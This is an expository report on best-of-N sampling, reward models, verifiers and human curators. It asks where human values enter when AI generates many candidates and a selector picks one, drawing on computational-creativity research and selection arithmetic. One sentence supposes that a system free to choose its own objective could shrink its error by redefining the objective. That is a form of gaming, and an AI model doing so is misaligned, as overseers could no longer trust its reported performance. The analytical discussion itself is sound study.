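# Where human values enter when AI produces many candidates and a selector chooses among them

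## What does it mean to generate many candidates and choose among them?

Many AI systems now produce their output in two steps. A model generates multiple possible answers to the same request, and then a selector, such as another model, a test or a person, chooses which to keep. Much of the effort to make AI serve human values goes into training the generating model. If the second step mostly determines what reaches people, some of that effort may belong there instead.

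Suppose a magazine wants one short poem about winter. A program writes 1,000 poems, a scorer ranks them, and an editor reads the top twenty and publishes one. The program is the generator, and each poem is a candidate, an output that could be chosen. A selector is anyone or anything that decides which candidates are kept, so the scorer and the editor are both selectors. The editor is also a curator, a person who picks from candidates for an audience or for use.

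The scorer could be a verifier, a reward model or a language-model judge. A verifier is a selector that checks correctness. If the magazine wants haiku, a few lines of code can count syllables and throw out every poem that breaks the pattern. A proof checker in mathematics checks correctness exactly, while a suite of software tests does so only approximately, since a program can pass every test and still contain a bug. Correct syllables don't make a haiku good, so the magazine needs another scorer to rank the remaining poems. It could show readers pairs of poems, ask which they prefer in each pair, and fit a reward model that gives any new poem a number in line with those preferences. Or it could write a rubric ("fresh imagery, no clichés about snow") and use a language model as a judge to grade the poems against it.

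Either way, the result is a number called the proxy score. It stands in for the poem's true value, which is how good the poem is by the standard the magazine meant the scorer to represent, such as what its readers would enjoy and remember. "True" means only that a score can be wrong, not that readers agree or that anyone can measure the value directly. Taste is the ability to tell which of several acceptable poems is worth keeping when no exact test exists.

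### The best-of-N procedure

The simplest way to put these parts together is best-of-N sampling. Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment*, describe two steps: the generator produces N candidates for the same prompt, and a score function picks the one with the highest score. In symbols, for a prompt $x$, candidates $y_1, \dots, y_N$ and a proxy score $r$, the procedure returns

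$$y^* = \arg\max_{i \in \{1,\dots,N\}} r(x, y_i).$$

If the editor went home and the magazine printed whatever came top, the winter poem would be a best-of-1,000.

Best-of-N strongly favors the highest-scoring poems. Let $F$ be the share of the generator's output that scores no higher than a given poem. As long as no single poem is likely to turn up twice, a formula that Schweisthal and colleagues use implies that best-of-N returns that poem roughly $N \times F^{N-1}$ times as often as a single draw would. With N at 1,000, a poem at the 99.9th percentile of scores becomes about 368 times as likely to appear, while a poem at the 99th percentile becomes about 23 times less likely. The generator's ordinary poems almost never appear, and a small change in how the scorer ranks the top few changes which poem is printed.

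The printed poem may or may not be any better. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) proves that a properly tuned version of best-of-N is optimal for win rate, which is based on head-to-head comparisons. Schweisthal and colleagues show a case with school mathematics problems in which the proxy score kept rising with N, the number of candidates, while accuracy peaked and then fell.

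Best-of-N does not change the generator. Schweisthal and colleagues give the example of a car manufacturer that has feedback from its users and an in-car assistant that runs on another company's model. The manufacturer can request as many responses as it likes but cannot change the model's parameters. Apart from wording the prompt, choosing among responses is almost the only way it can influence what the assistant says.

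### Alignment and the reward model

Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to act on people's actual values and intentions. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, defines values broadly as systematic preferences, or criteria for ranking some options above others. By that definition, even a syllable counter embodies a value, though a very thin one. According to *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), alignment work in practice means steering a model toward outputs that people judge to fit certain preferences, and the researchers who do it rarely define the values involved.

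The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of outputs. Developers fit a reward model to the comparisons, then adjust the generator so that it more often produces outputs the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) surveys the method from a statistician's point of view.

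Liu and colleagues point out that best-of-N can use the same reward model as a reranker instead of a training objective. The magazine's scorer could therefore pick one poem from today's 1,000, or the magazine could use it to train the generator so that the next 1,000 are closer to what it scores highly. In the second case, the selector's preferences end up inside the generator, which makes it harder to say where the values are than the two-step picture suggests.

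### An older account of producing and choosing

That picture goes back to a 1960 article by the American psychologist Donald T. Campbell, "Blind Variation and Selective Retention in Creative Thought as in Other Knowledge Processes". Campbell held that thinkers try out ideas without knowing beforehand which will work, and keep the ones that do. He called this process "fundamental to all inductive achievements, to all genuine increases in knowledge", in a line that Gary Cziko quotes in *Without Miracles*.

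Simonton (2022), in *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity*, traces the idea further back, to philosophical writings by Bain, Souriau, Mach and Poincaré, and corrects two misreadings for which Simonton takes some of the blame. Campbell did not rest the theory on Darwin, whom the article never cites, and "blind" never meant random. Campbell left the word without a precise definition. Simonton supplies one by measuring its opposite, how *sighted* an idea is:

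$$s = p \, u \, v,$$

where $p$ is the probability that the idea comes to mind at the outset, $u$ is how useful it turns out to be, and $v$ is how much the thinker already knew about that usefulness. All three run from 0 to 1. When all three equal 1, the thinker hits on the right answer at once and knows it to be right, and there is nothing left to select.

The formula describes what happens in one person's head, so it applies only loosely to a language model, but it is still relevant to the magazine's poems. Once developers have trained a generator on a great deal of human verse and tuned it to readers' preferences, its variations are no longer blind in Campbell's sense, because some of the choosing happened before it produced the first poem.

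Campbell also had a term for the scorer's role, "vicarious selector", which Heylighen explains as an internal mechanism that stands in for natural selection. For example, a bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry before any poison can kill it. The taste is a proxy, and occasionally a sweet fruit is poisonous. Natural selection weeds out animals whose tastes systematically mislead them, but nothing comparable happens to a poem scorer unless someone checks its choices against what readers think.

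Gabora (2013) disputes the division between producing and choosing. Discussing Picasso's sketches for *Guernica*, Gabora argues that making one sketch changes the criteria by which the artist judges the next, so the sketches never form a pool to select from. This objection doesn't seem to apply to a thousand poems generated independently from one prompt, but it does apply once the editor reads a few dozen, notices that the good ones never mention snow, and rewrites the prompt.

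### What has become cheap and what has not

The price of generating a variation has fallen a great deal since 1960. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, report an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science, cost about $300 per thousand questions. Less than 18 months later, a newer model reached the same score for 40 cents per thousand.

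The figure rests on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill, and Roodman and Bye warn against reading it as exact. The fall also slows, from about 75-fold a year when a level of performance is new to under 5-fold two years later. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a lower estimate of 5- to 10-fold a year. The most serious qualification is Zhu's finding in *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) that prices adjusted for quality roughly halved each year, but the buyer's price per completed task stopped falling, because reasoning models' use of tokens (the units of text for which providers charge) grew faster than the price of tokens fell. These findings are compatible, because a buyer who is content with a fixed level of performance pays less and less for it, while a buyer who moves to models that reason at greater length may not save anything. The first case is probably the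 one that applies to short poems.

An editor who spends a minute on each poem needs nearly 17 hours to read 1,000 of them. *VidTune* (2026), which presents a tool for making video soundtracks with generated music, describes creative effort moving from making to choosing, with review and comparison as the new bottleneck. According to *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026), evaluators under a heavier load rely more on mental shortcuts that disfavour novelty, so having many candidates can change which kind is chosen.

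Machines can relieve some of this. The same article describes a study by Kireyev and colleagues of 153 idea contests with over 74,000 submissions. Their prediction model combined ratings from a language model with past ratings from human experts. Using it, the contest platform could find every finalist the sponsors had chosen while reviewing 28.4% fewer submissions than if it had sorted them by the experts' average score. However, most of the gain came from reweighting the human ratings to match the sponsors' preferences, and little came from the language model's ratings.

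An editor can form a view of a poem by reading it, but a proposed drug needs an experiment, and a research idea may need a year of work before anyone knows whether it was good, however little effort it took to write down. In software, *When Code Gets Cheap, Evaluation Gets Scarce* (2026) describes knowing whether a result is right as the step that takes effort, but adds that a trustworthy verdict can be scarce either because it is hard to produce or because nobody asks for it. In the project it reports, the person who used the software was also an expert in its subject and could judge it with almost no effort. Progress depended on whether anyone asked for that judgement and on what the check covered.

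But *Judgement in the Age of Jev* (2026) argues that if scoring becomes as easy as writing, the constraint on organisations may move to other things, including the evidence an evaluation rests on and the criteria it applies. A language-model judge could apply "no clichés about snow" to a million poems, but making scoring easier doesn't settle whether the magazine should want poems without snow.

### Where values can enter

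Somebody's values can affect a winter poem in at least six places between the decision to commission it and its printing.

1. The choice of problem. Someone decided that the page should carry a poem, that it should be short, and that it should be about winter. No scorer further along can turn it into an obituary.
2. The generator's training. The texts that developers collected, and the preferences they trained in afterwards, make some poems common and others almost unobtainable.
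3. The pool of candidates. The prompt and the sampling settings affect which 1,000 poems come into existence. If none of them is funny, a funny poem cannot win.
4. The selection criterion, whether a reward model, a rubric or a test. This includes the decision about whose preferences to collect: the magazine's subscribers, say, or paid raters who have never opened it.
5. The decision to stop. Somebody settles on 1,000 poems and not ten or a million. Schweisthal and colleagues treat the size of N as a decision in its own right, because the proxy score alone cannot reveal the best value, and one of their rules falls back to N = 1, which is no selection at all, when the evidence of improvement is too weak.
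6. The final human choice. The editor prints one of the top twenty, or dislikes them all and prints a photograph.

### The claim in a strong and a weak form

This report examines the claim that, as generation becomes easy, aligning AI with human values becomes a problem about selectors. The strong version is that values now enter *only* through the selector, while the weak version is that the selector has become the most consequential of several places where they enter. An idea similar to the strong version appears in popular writing about AI and taste. Belshaw's *The system can generate options. It cannot supply ownership* quotes Raj Nandan Sharma's description of it, in which AI produces many outputs and a human waits at the end to pick. Sharma thinks that role is too narrow and prefers that people actively shape the work.

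The strong form fails if changing anything else on the list, while keeping the selector fixed, changes the values that the printed poem expresses. Training the generator on a different body of poetry would very likely do this. The strong form is most plausible in situations like the car manufacturer's, where somebody else has already built the generator. Even then, it is true only for the manufacturer, not for the company that trained the model.

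On the main rival view, many human values enter before selection. Language models absorb values from their training text, as Heylighen argues, and people add more through the problems they set, so the selector picks among options that already carry those values. *Norms at a Price* (2026) adds that training on scored behaviour favours systems that pass the evaluation. It therefore proposes that a system's architecture rule out impermissible options, leaving less clear-cut cases to dispositions and oversight.

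The weak form is harder to dismiss. To test it, we could replace the selector while keeping the generator and its instructions, then replace what comes before the selector while keeping the selector, and compare how much each change affects the true value of the result. *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (2026) describes a finding that comes close to the first half of this test. In chains of collaborative coding, AI raters inflated their scores, favoured their own outputs and could not tell human-guided work from machine-guided work. Yet replacing a human selector with an AI one did not make the results worse, as long as a human still wrote the instructions. This is some evidence against the weak form, but it is only one finding, and it comes from coding, where anyone can run a program to see whether it works.

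## What did research on creative programs learn about making and judging?

Researchers in computational creativity were building programs that write poems, harmonise chorales or paint pictures decades before today's language models. They have long argued about how much credit a program deserves when a person picks out its best work. *Computational Creativity* (Colton and Wiggins, 2012) defines the field as the study and engineering of systems that take on particular responsibilities and behave in ways that unbiased observers would deem creative. Judging the output is one of those responsibilities, so researchers have had to work out what changes when a program does the judging.

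### Why the field scoffed at "mere generation"

Tony Veale, who hosted the field's annual conference in Dublin in 2012, gave it the slogan "Scoffing at mere generation for more than a decade". Ventura reports in *Mere Generation* (2016) that the registration packets at the 2015 meeting held buttons with the words "mere generation" struck through. The slogan and buttons reflected how the conference chose papers. Colton and Wiggins report that a paper had little chance of acceptance if it only explained how to generate a certain type of artefact, and that it needed to describe software that could evaluate what it produced.

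Researchers scorn programs that only generate, partly because making something new is trivially easy. Even a random string of words can be new. A programmer who throws away the bad output before anyone sees it also makes the program look better than it is. Elton (1993), in *Towards Artificial Creativity*, described creativity as generation followed by evaluation and emphasized evaluation. Colton, in *Creativity Versus the Perception of Creativity in Computational Systems* (2008), drew on experience building a mathematical discovery program and an automated painter to argue that output alone is a poor basis for assessment. Colton and Wiggins go further and say that a program that cannot judge its own poems is not a poet.

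### Three sets of rules

Research on creative programs usually starts from Margaret Boden's book *The Creative Mind* (1990), which describes creative work as movement through a space of possibilities. *Exploratory* creativity finds new things within the space, while *transformational* creativity changes the rules that define it. *Universe of Thoughts* (2025) still uses this distinction to sort the ways a language model can reason.

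Wiggins (2006), in *A preliminary framework for description, analysis and comparison of creative systems*, noticed that Boden had run together the rules for what belongs in the space and the rules for finding it. Wiggins separated them and added a third set:

- R defines what counts as a candidate. For a haiku in English, that might be 17 syllables in three lines. R holds what people in a domain broadly agree on.
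- T defines how to search. It holds an individual's technique. An expert organist and a struggling student may share the rules of Bach's chorale harmony, but they don't share a T.
- E defines how to evaluate. R decides whether something is a haiku, and E decides whether it is a good one.

Suppose the magazine from the winter-poem example has settled on haiku. The editor's decision to print a haiku sits in R. T covers the developers' choice of training text, the wording of the prompt and the sampling settings. The rubric, the reward model and the editor's own preferences belong to E. In plainer notation than Wiggins's, the whole process is

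$$\text{output} = \mathrm{select}_{E}\big(\mathrm{search}_{R,T,E}(\top)\big),$$

where $\top$ is the empty concept, a poem with nothing in it yet.

E appears twice in this formula. Wiggins let the search draw on the evaluation rules because a creator's technique may well depend on what the creator values. *Creativity and Markov Decision Processes* (2024) restates the framework for a standard model of sequential decisions, and evaluation influences the search strategy there too. So even a framework that formally separates making from judging lets values influence the making. Wiggins wrote that the question of what E should contain could "safely be left for another time".

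The framework helps explain why a pool of candidates is disappointing. If no poem that R allows would satisfy E, the editor has to change R or E. If R allows good haiku but the search never reaches them, Wiggins calls the problem "generative uninspiration", and the usual remedy is to change T. A stricter judge would not help the magazine in that case, because the pool contains no good haiku to choose.

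The search can also go outside R, which Wiggins calls "aberration". Suppose the generator writes a wonderful poem of 16 syllables. The syllable counter deletes it before the editor sees it. Wiggins suggests that if the audience accepts such an output, it may make sense to revise R. Boden's favourite example of transformation works this way. Kekulé's proposal that carbon atoms in benzene form a ring broke the existing rule that they form chains, but chemists could judge it by a standard they already had, namely whether it explained the data. Wiggins left the question of how a discovery might change E itself for future work.

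### Seven ways to produce a haiku

In a 2016 paper, Ventura arranges programs along a spectrum from pure chance to something like creation, and asks whether each program's output has novelty, value and *intentionality*, meaning the output results from a goal.

First, in *randomization*, the program only strings words together. A web tool gave Ventura "sadistic ideal adopter / devil seducer diametric / accursed blabbermouth". The number of possible word strings grows so fast with length that such a poem is almost certainly new and almost certainly worthless. In *plagiarization*, the program copies a haiku from a collection of good ones, so the result is good but not new. The haiku might describe a cricket disturbing a sleeping child while a man on the porch smokes and smiles. In *memorization*, the program stores the collection in a model and reproduces it, perhaps with mistakes. Ventura imagines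 the sleeping child becoming "creeping mold" and the smoker choking to death. Such changes might even improve the poem, but the program cannot judge whether they do.

*Generalization* means learning patterns instead of whole poems, such as which parts of speech go where, with a tendency towards 17 syllables and words about nature. The output can now be both new and good, but it can also be silly, like Ventura's example that ends "a fish blows or falls", because the program may output anything that fits the patterns.

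*Filtration* adds a fitness function, a formula that scores each finished poem. The program generates and scores poems until one reaches a threshold. (If a share $p of poems reach it, this takes $1/p$ attempts on average.) The fish poem would probably fail because its images don't fit together. Another poem from the same model, ending "a tree drinks or sleeps", could pass.

Explicit intention first appears at this level. The random program produces novelty and the plagiarising program produces value, but neither has any representation of the quality it produces. The generalizing program represents both to some degree, but only implicitly, through its pressure against copying and its leaning towards 17 syllables. The fitness function is the first goal that is separate from the means of reaching it. It can assess value by scoring mood or coherence, and novelty by measuring distance from the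 poems in the collection. The program then rejects poems that fall short. Ventura notes that the model can take more risks because the filter vets its poems afterwards, and that a filter that counts syllables adds little if the model already counts them.

Philosophers often mean something stronger by intention. In *Creativity Reconsidered*, Pearson, Dennis and Cheong (2026) want to abandon what they describe as a common view, that creativity requires consciously represented goals. One argument for that view is Berys Gaut's example of a person who knocks over some paints and happens to produce a beautiful picture. A fitness function isn't conscious of anything, and the intention behind it is usually the programmer's. We can find where values enter by asking whose wishes the function records, even if the program has no intentions of its own. A separate function makes those wishes easier to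 find and change.

The last two levels add to the loop. *Inception* adds a knowledge base of facts, metaphors and relations among words, so the generator writes better poems and the threshold can rise. *Creation* adds perception, which would let a program judge how the poem looks on the page and sounds when read aloud.

The haiku are illustrations, not test results. Ventura wrote or adapted most of them by hand and credits the improvement from the fish haiku to the tree haiku to "serendipitous word choices", so a person with taste did some of the filtering. Ventura wanted colleagues to stop scoffing. Even the strictest threshold the paper proposes, intentional novelty together with intentional value, requires only that a program can filter its output, and many programs could by 2016.

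### How much credit does the curator deserve?

Colton and Wiggins propose looking at a program's *curation coefficient*, the share of its output that a person thinks fit to show. They imagine a programmer who judges only one in a thousand of a program's poems good enough to present in public, and publishes those in an anthology. Readers might object to any strong claim about the computer's creativity, because the programmer took on so much of the creative responsibility by choosing the poems, and the software at best provided inspiration.

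The curator in the example gets so much of the credit because the program sent everything it produced, and nothing else in the process could tell a good poem from a bad one. An editor who accepts one in a thousand poems from human poets does not become a poet by doing so, because those poets have already thrown away most of their drafts and sent only what they thought was good.

The coefficient also depends on both the generator and the curator. A weak generator with a lenient curator could score the same as a strong generator with a fussy one, so we can't judge the quality of the poems from the coefficient unless we also know the curator's standard. The coefficient does suggest how much the curator's taste could have influenced the anthology.

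Colton, Charnley and Pease, in *Computational Creativity Theory* (2011), offer a more detailed way to divide the responsibility. Their FACE model covers four kinds of product: framing information, such as a commentary on the work; aesthetic measures; concepts; and expressions of those concepts, such as finished poems. A program can produce an instance of each kind or invent a method for producing it, which gives eight possible acts. A bar marks an act that a person performed. A program that invents a poem template and fills it in, while its programmer supplies the measure of quality, comes out as

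$$\langle \overline{A^g}, C^g, E^g \rangle.$$

Here $E$ stands for expression, not evaluation, and $g$ marks the production of an instance. *Some Empirical Criteria for Attributing Creativity to a Computer Program* (Ritchie, 2007) instead estimates a program's worth largely from the novelty, typicality and quality of its output. Two programs could do equally well on such measures even if one relied on a person for the aesthetic judgement.

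Any division of creativity between a program and its programmer is rough. After an April 2011 exhibition of work by The Painting Fool, Colton's automated painter, visitors kept asking how much of the creativity was the software's. Colton (2012) "somewhat arbitrarily" attributed 10% to the software and 90% to himself.

### What happens when the program does the choosing

Those questions led Colton to the *latent heat effect*, named for the way melting ice absorbs heat for a while without getting warmer. Colton and Wiggins argue that giving a program more creative responsibility doesn't improve its output at first. If the programmer lets the software choose its best poems, the published poems will probably get worse, even though observers may consider the software slightly more creative.

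Colton and Wiggins give the example of a program that turned newspaper articles into poems, at first by filling in templates. Its builders then enabled it to make its own templates, invent an aesthetic measure suited to the article and the mood of the day, and write a commentary on what it had done. Colton and Wiggins consider this progress for computational creativity but a setback for poetry, because readers would regard the simple version's poems as better.

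This is only one case, and it is confounded because the builders handed over templates, judging and commentary together. The drop in quality might have come from the templates. Colton and Wiggins also don't give any readers' ratings. The effect is plausible where the person who steps back has better taste than the program that takes over, but it isn't universal, since it did not appear when an AI took over the selecting in the coding chains described earlier.

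Colton wanted The Painting Fool to make scenes resembling the Manhattan skyline from the Staten Island ferry, so he wrote a fitness function that rewarded certain correlations among the size, shape, colour and position of rectangles. *Automatic Invention of Fitness Functions with Application to Scene Generation* (2008) describes the next step, in which software invented such functions. Colton gave the ingredients of his function to HR, a mathematical discovery program, which combined them into new functions. The Painting Fool then evolved a cityscape for each of ten invented functions. One of them favoured having more buildings in the centre of the picture, and its highest-scoring scene had buildings stacked on top of each other.

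Colton and Wiggins were pleased with the picture. They concede that it is hardly Picasso, but they regard this kind of surprise as essential to the field. An engineer who wanted a plausible skyline would call the same picture a failure of the fitness function. Nothing in the program distinguishes the two verdicts, which depend on whether someone likes the stacked buildings when they see them afterwards. People had also made several choices already, since HR worked from concepts that Colton supplied.

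In Colton's essay *From Computational Creativity to Creative AI and Back Again*, a program first becomes "appreciative" when its owner encodes personal preferences in a fitness function, and then "artistic" when it invents its own fitness functions. At the next stage, it produces pictures that its owner finds unpalatable, and may gradually change the owner's taste. Colton sees this as progress, but it would worry someone trying to keep a system in line with human values, because the selector departs from its owner's standards and then changes them.

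Researchers in the field also learned to distrust the top score. Colton and Wiggins report that evolutionary art researchers have often been more interested in images from the second-best tenth of the population than from the best tenth, because the lower-scoring images were interesting in less predictable ways. Quality-diversity search, which keeps the best candidate of each kind, is one way to avoid depending on a single winner.

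A more basic problem for any selector is that part of a work's value may lie outside the work. Colton shows people a short poem called "Childbirth" and tells them that a woman wrote it, then that a convicted paedophile did, then that a computer program did, before admitting to having written it. The words stay the same, but the reader's interpretation changes each time, and Colton argues that readers find little left to interpret when they hear that a program wrote it. A scorer that sees only the text has to give all four versions the same score. If the scorer is also told who the author was, somebody still has to decide how much that should count. The demonstration is a provocation, not an experiment, and it won't persuade readers who think a poem should stand on its own.

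### What today's generative models leave out

*A Process-centric Analysis of Modern Generative AI As Computational Creativity* (Ventura, 2026) applies the field's older frameworks to the models behind current text, image, music and video generators. In Wiggins's terms, training data largely determines R and T, and nothing explicit corresponds to E during generation. Evaluation happens during training, when an objective function measures the model's error and the training procedure adjusts the parameters to reduce it. After training, the standard of quality exists only in those parameters, which make some outputs more probable than others. No step examines the finished output, and the model cannot discard it and start over.

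This puts an ordinary model at generalization on the 2016 spectrum, with implicit filtration built in by training. On the FACE model, people still work one level up, choosing the data and the objective. Ventura points out that if a system could choose its own objective, the easiest way for it to reduce its error would be to change the objective until nothing counted as an error.

Ventura doubts that reinforcement learning from human feedback might supply the missing evaluation, partly because it is probably not done on the final product. That reason looks weak for language models, since a reward model typically scores whole responses. But this scoring happens during training, so when a user later asks for a haiku, no reward model scores the result unless someone has added one.

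Ventura analyzes only the model working on its own, and asks whether a separate module could evaluate the work and feed its verdict back. Many systems do include a separate evaluator, as in best-of-N sampling, and a coding agent can run tests on its program and try again when they fail. The claim that nothing checks the finished work is therefore true only of the model on its own. An earlier program, The Painting Fool, could also evaluate its work. In *The Painting Fool Sees! New Projects with the Automated Painter*, Colton, Halskov and colleagues gave it machine vision to use before, during and after painting. According to Colton in Smithsonian Magazine's *These Abstract Portraits Were Painted By An Artificial Intelligence Program*, it learned over about 100 portraits that pencils suit bleak pictures but not vibrant ones.

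Adding a judge doesn't remove all the gaps. Plain best-of-N always returns something, even when all 1,000 poems are bad, so it needs a minimum score to be able to reject them all. If the judge is another language model, its standards come from training data and objectives that people chose, as the generator's do, and from any rubric people wrote for it.

### Putting the filter inside the generator

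Ventura's 2016 paper also contains the best objection to treating the selector as the natural home of values. It compares two haiku programs that use the same knowledge. The first generates at random and scores each result for syllable count ($y$), line count ($l$), theme ($t$) and meaning ($s$), using

$$\text{fitness} = \alpha_y y + \alpha_l l + \alpha_t t + \alpha_s s,$$

where the weights $\alpha$ state how much each feature matters. The second program picks a theme, finds words that suit it, chooses a set that makes 17 syllables in three lines, and reorders them until they make acceptable sense. Given enough time for the first and a broad enough vocabulary for the second, Ventura argues, the two could produce the same poems.

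In practice, the first program might never finish, because a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows $10^{48}$ possible strings of twelve words. But a preference for poems about nature can still be built into either a scoring formula or the list of words from which the generator draws, and a reader who sees only the poems may be unable to tell which. Reinforcement learning from human feedback also moves preferences into the generator, on a much larger scale.

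The second program still selects, but it judges parts of a poem instead of whole poems, rejecting word sets that don't fit and word orders that don't make sense. Ventura also notes that the filtering program can explain why a poem is good but not how it came about, while the second program can give some account of both. Ventura adds that it might be easier for a program to modify its fitness function than its generative process, but suspects this could be an accident of how the two examples are written. If the difference holds more generally, it is a reason to correct a system's values in the selector, even when many of those values are in the generator.

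Building selection into the generator can also hide it. AM, an early program for discovering mathematics, produced a higher share of interesting results than HR did, so the curation coefficient would have made it look better at mathematics. But AM never formed as many concepts in a session as it had rules for producing them. Colton and colleagues conclude that it was fine-tuned to produce certain results, which means its programmer had done much of the selecting before the program ran.

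## How much can choosing achieve, and is judging easier than producing?

Suppose the magazine cannot change its generator and can only choose among its poems. The printed poem's quality then depends on how many poems the magazine requests, how much they vary, and how closely the scorer's ranking follows their true value. With a few assumptions, we can work out how much each factor matters.

### The arithmetic of a fixed generator

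We assume that the true value of the generator's poems, measured in standard deviations above the average poem, follows a normal distribution (a bell curve). We also assume that the proxy score is normal and correlates with true value at 0.6, where 1 would mean a perfect ranking and 0 a random one. With that correlation, the scorer picks the better of two random poems about 70% of the time.

In this model (strictly, the two quantities must be jointly normal), a poem that scores 2 standard deviations above average has an expected true value of only 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. The rest of its score is error in its favour. The winner of best-of-N gets the same discount:

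$$\mathbb{E}[\text{true value of winner}] = 0.6 \times \mathbb{E}[\text{highest of } N \text{ normal draws}].$$

| Poems (N) | Perfect judge | Correlation 0.8 | Correlation 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.23 | 0.92 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 2.01 | 1.50 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.59 | 1.94 |

The magazine's best-of-1,000 poem has an expected true value of 1.94, which would put it ahead of about 97% of what the generator writes. This is a large gain without any change to the generator, but each tenfold increase in the pool adds less than the one before. A perfect judge would need only about 24 poems to reach 1.94, so the other 976 are needed only because the scorer makes mistakes.

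If the scorer's correlation rises to 0.8, it gets about 80% of random pairs right instead of 70%, and the winner of 1,000 poems rises to 2.59. The magazine would need about 75,000 poems to match that with the old scorer. So once the pool is large, a moderately better judge can improve the winner far more than generating many more candidates.

The quality of the chosen poem still depends on the generator. If new training raises the average poem by one standard deviation without changing the spread, every figure in the table rises by one. If training makes the poems more alike and halves their spread, it also halves the gain from selection. The figures hold only if the scorer is as reliable among the top few poems as among average ones. This condition fails when the scorer's errors grow with selection, as a later section explains.

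### How far best-of-N can move the output

Pool size also limits how far selection can change what the magazine prints, however the scorer ranks the poems. Best-of-N can't return a poem more than N times as often as a single draw would, because the poem has only N chances to appear. If the generator produces a funny winter poem once in a million attempts, and each pool holds 1,000 poems, a scorer that always ranks funny poems first will find one in at most one of every thousand pools.

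The usual measure of the overall change is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For each poem that best-of-N returns, take the factor by which selection made it more likely, take the logarithm of that factor, and average over the poems returned. The factor is $N \times F^{N-1}$, as before, where $F$ is the poem's rank on a scale from 0 to 1. The logarithm of the winner's rank averages $-1/N$, so the divergence is at most

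$$\log N + (N-1)\left(-\frac{1}{N}\right) = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}.$$

Selection moves the output away from the generator's ordinary behaviour by at most the natural logarithm of the pool size, minus an amount that soon gets close to 1. The shift equals this bound when no two poems tie, and ties can only reduce it. The bound is 1.40 for ten poems, 3.62 for 100 and 5.91 for 1,000, so thousands of extra poems change the distribution only modestly.

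The formula doesn't depend on whether the scorer has good taste, so ranking the poems by average word length would move the output about as far as ranking them by beauty. The perfect judge who gets to 1.94 with 24 poems moves the distribution by 2.22, while the scorer with a correlation of 0.6 moves it by 5.91 for the same gain. The extra movement favours whatever the scorer mistakes for quality. If those mistakes are random, this may do little harm, but if the scorer slightly overrates long poems, the magazine will end up printing long poems.

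### When the right answer is already in the pool

For questions with correct answers, researchers can measure how much a selector misses. The *generation-verification gap* is how often the pool contains at least one correct candidate, minus how often the selector picks one. If 90 out of 100 questions have a correct answer in the pool and the selector picks one for 70 of them, the gap is 20 percentage points.

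*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) measured this gap on four sets of questions in mathematics, science and other academic subjects. Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an open model from Meta, wrote 100 answers to each question. The researchers compared several ways of choosing one, including their own system, Weaver, which combines 33 reward models and language-model judges.

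| Way of choosing | Correct answers | Remaining gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Take the first answer | 68.4% | 23.5 |
| Take the most common answer | 72.2% | 19.7 |
| One highly rated reward model | 72.7% | 19.2 |
| Plain average of ten reward models | 69.1% | 22.8 |
| Weaver | 87.7% | 4.2 |
| Perfect selector | 91.9% | 0 |

So for 23.5% of the questions, the first answer was wrong even though the pool held a correct one. The simple methods recovered little of this loss, and averaging ten reward models did worse than using one good one. Weaver closed nearly four fifths of the gap that majority voting left. It was also slightly more accurate than OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini, which scored 86.7% with a single answer.

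Weaver turns each verifier's scores into yes-or-no votes, drops the verifiers that seem unhelpful, and weights the rest according to their estimated accuracy. It needs correct labels for only about 1% of the questions because, with enough verifiers, it can estimate each one's accuracy from how often they agree. For example, if two verifiers make mistakes independently and each is right 80% of the time, they will agree on 68% of the answers, but if both guess at random, they will agree on 50%.

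The poem arithmetic helps explain why averaging several judges' scores can improve selection so much. If three judges' scores each correlate with true value at 0.6 and their errors are independent, the average correlates at about 0.79. Adding two equally mediocre judges would help the magazine nearly as much as multiplying its pool of poems by 75. But if all three judges make the same mistakes, their average is no better than one judge's score. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that the gains shrank as they added verifiers, which they attributed partly to shared biases on hard questions.

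Shared bias is a bigger worry for poems. Scorers trained on similar text and ratings from similar people may all score the same clichés highly, and a method that treats agreement as evidence of accuracy would then rate those scorers as more accurate. An answer key would expose the error in mathematics, but the magazine has none for poems, so it would have to ask readers.

In these experiments, no method of choosing could have solved 8.1% of the questions, because none of the 100 answers was correct. Only more attempts or a better generator could help with those questions.

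### The ceiling that imperfect tests impose

A year earlier, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) gave a more pessimistic analysis in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They studied a simple procedure for writing software, in which a model keeps producing programs until one passes a set of tests. The problem is false positives, which are incorrect programs that pass the tests.

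Suppose that for some task, 20% of a model's programs are correct and pass the tests, 10% are wrong and pass, and 70% fail. More attempts make it more likely that some program will pass, but the first one to pass will still be correct only two times in three. In the poem example, quality kept rising with N because a higher score always meant a better poem. A test suite that can only pass or fail programs can't rank the ones that pass, so quality levels off.

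Stroebl and colleagues tested this with two standard sets of short programming tasks. They used the original tests as the selector and a much more thorough set to check which programs were correct. Programs that passed the original tests were wrong more often when they came from weaker models. For many of these models, the share of passing programs that were correct was lower than GPT-4o's accuracy on a single attempt, so they could not have matched it however many times they resampled.

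They then added a penalty for bugs. A correct program earned 1 point, and a wrong one that passed lost from 0 to 8 points. Even with free computation, the best number of attempts was often below ten. Sometimes it was zero, meaning a user would do better not to rely on the model. This happens because a model tends to solve easy tasks in its first few attempts. The tasks still unsolved after that are harder, and a program that passes on one of them is more likely to be wrong.

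Much of the effect came from tasks with poor tests, so the ceiling depends on the particular selector, and better tests would raise it. The incorrect programs that passed the tests were also worse in ways the tests didn't measure, such as following the requested naming style less reliably. If this happens more widely, a selector's error rate may understate the harm its mistakes do.

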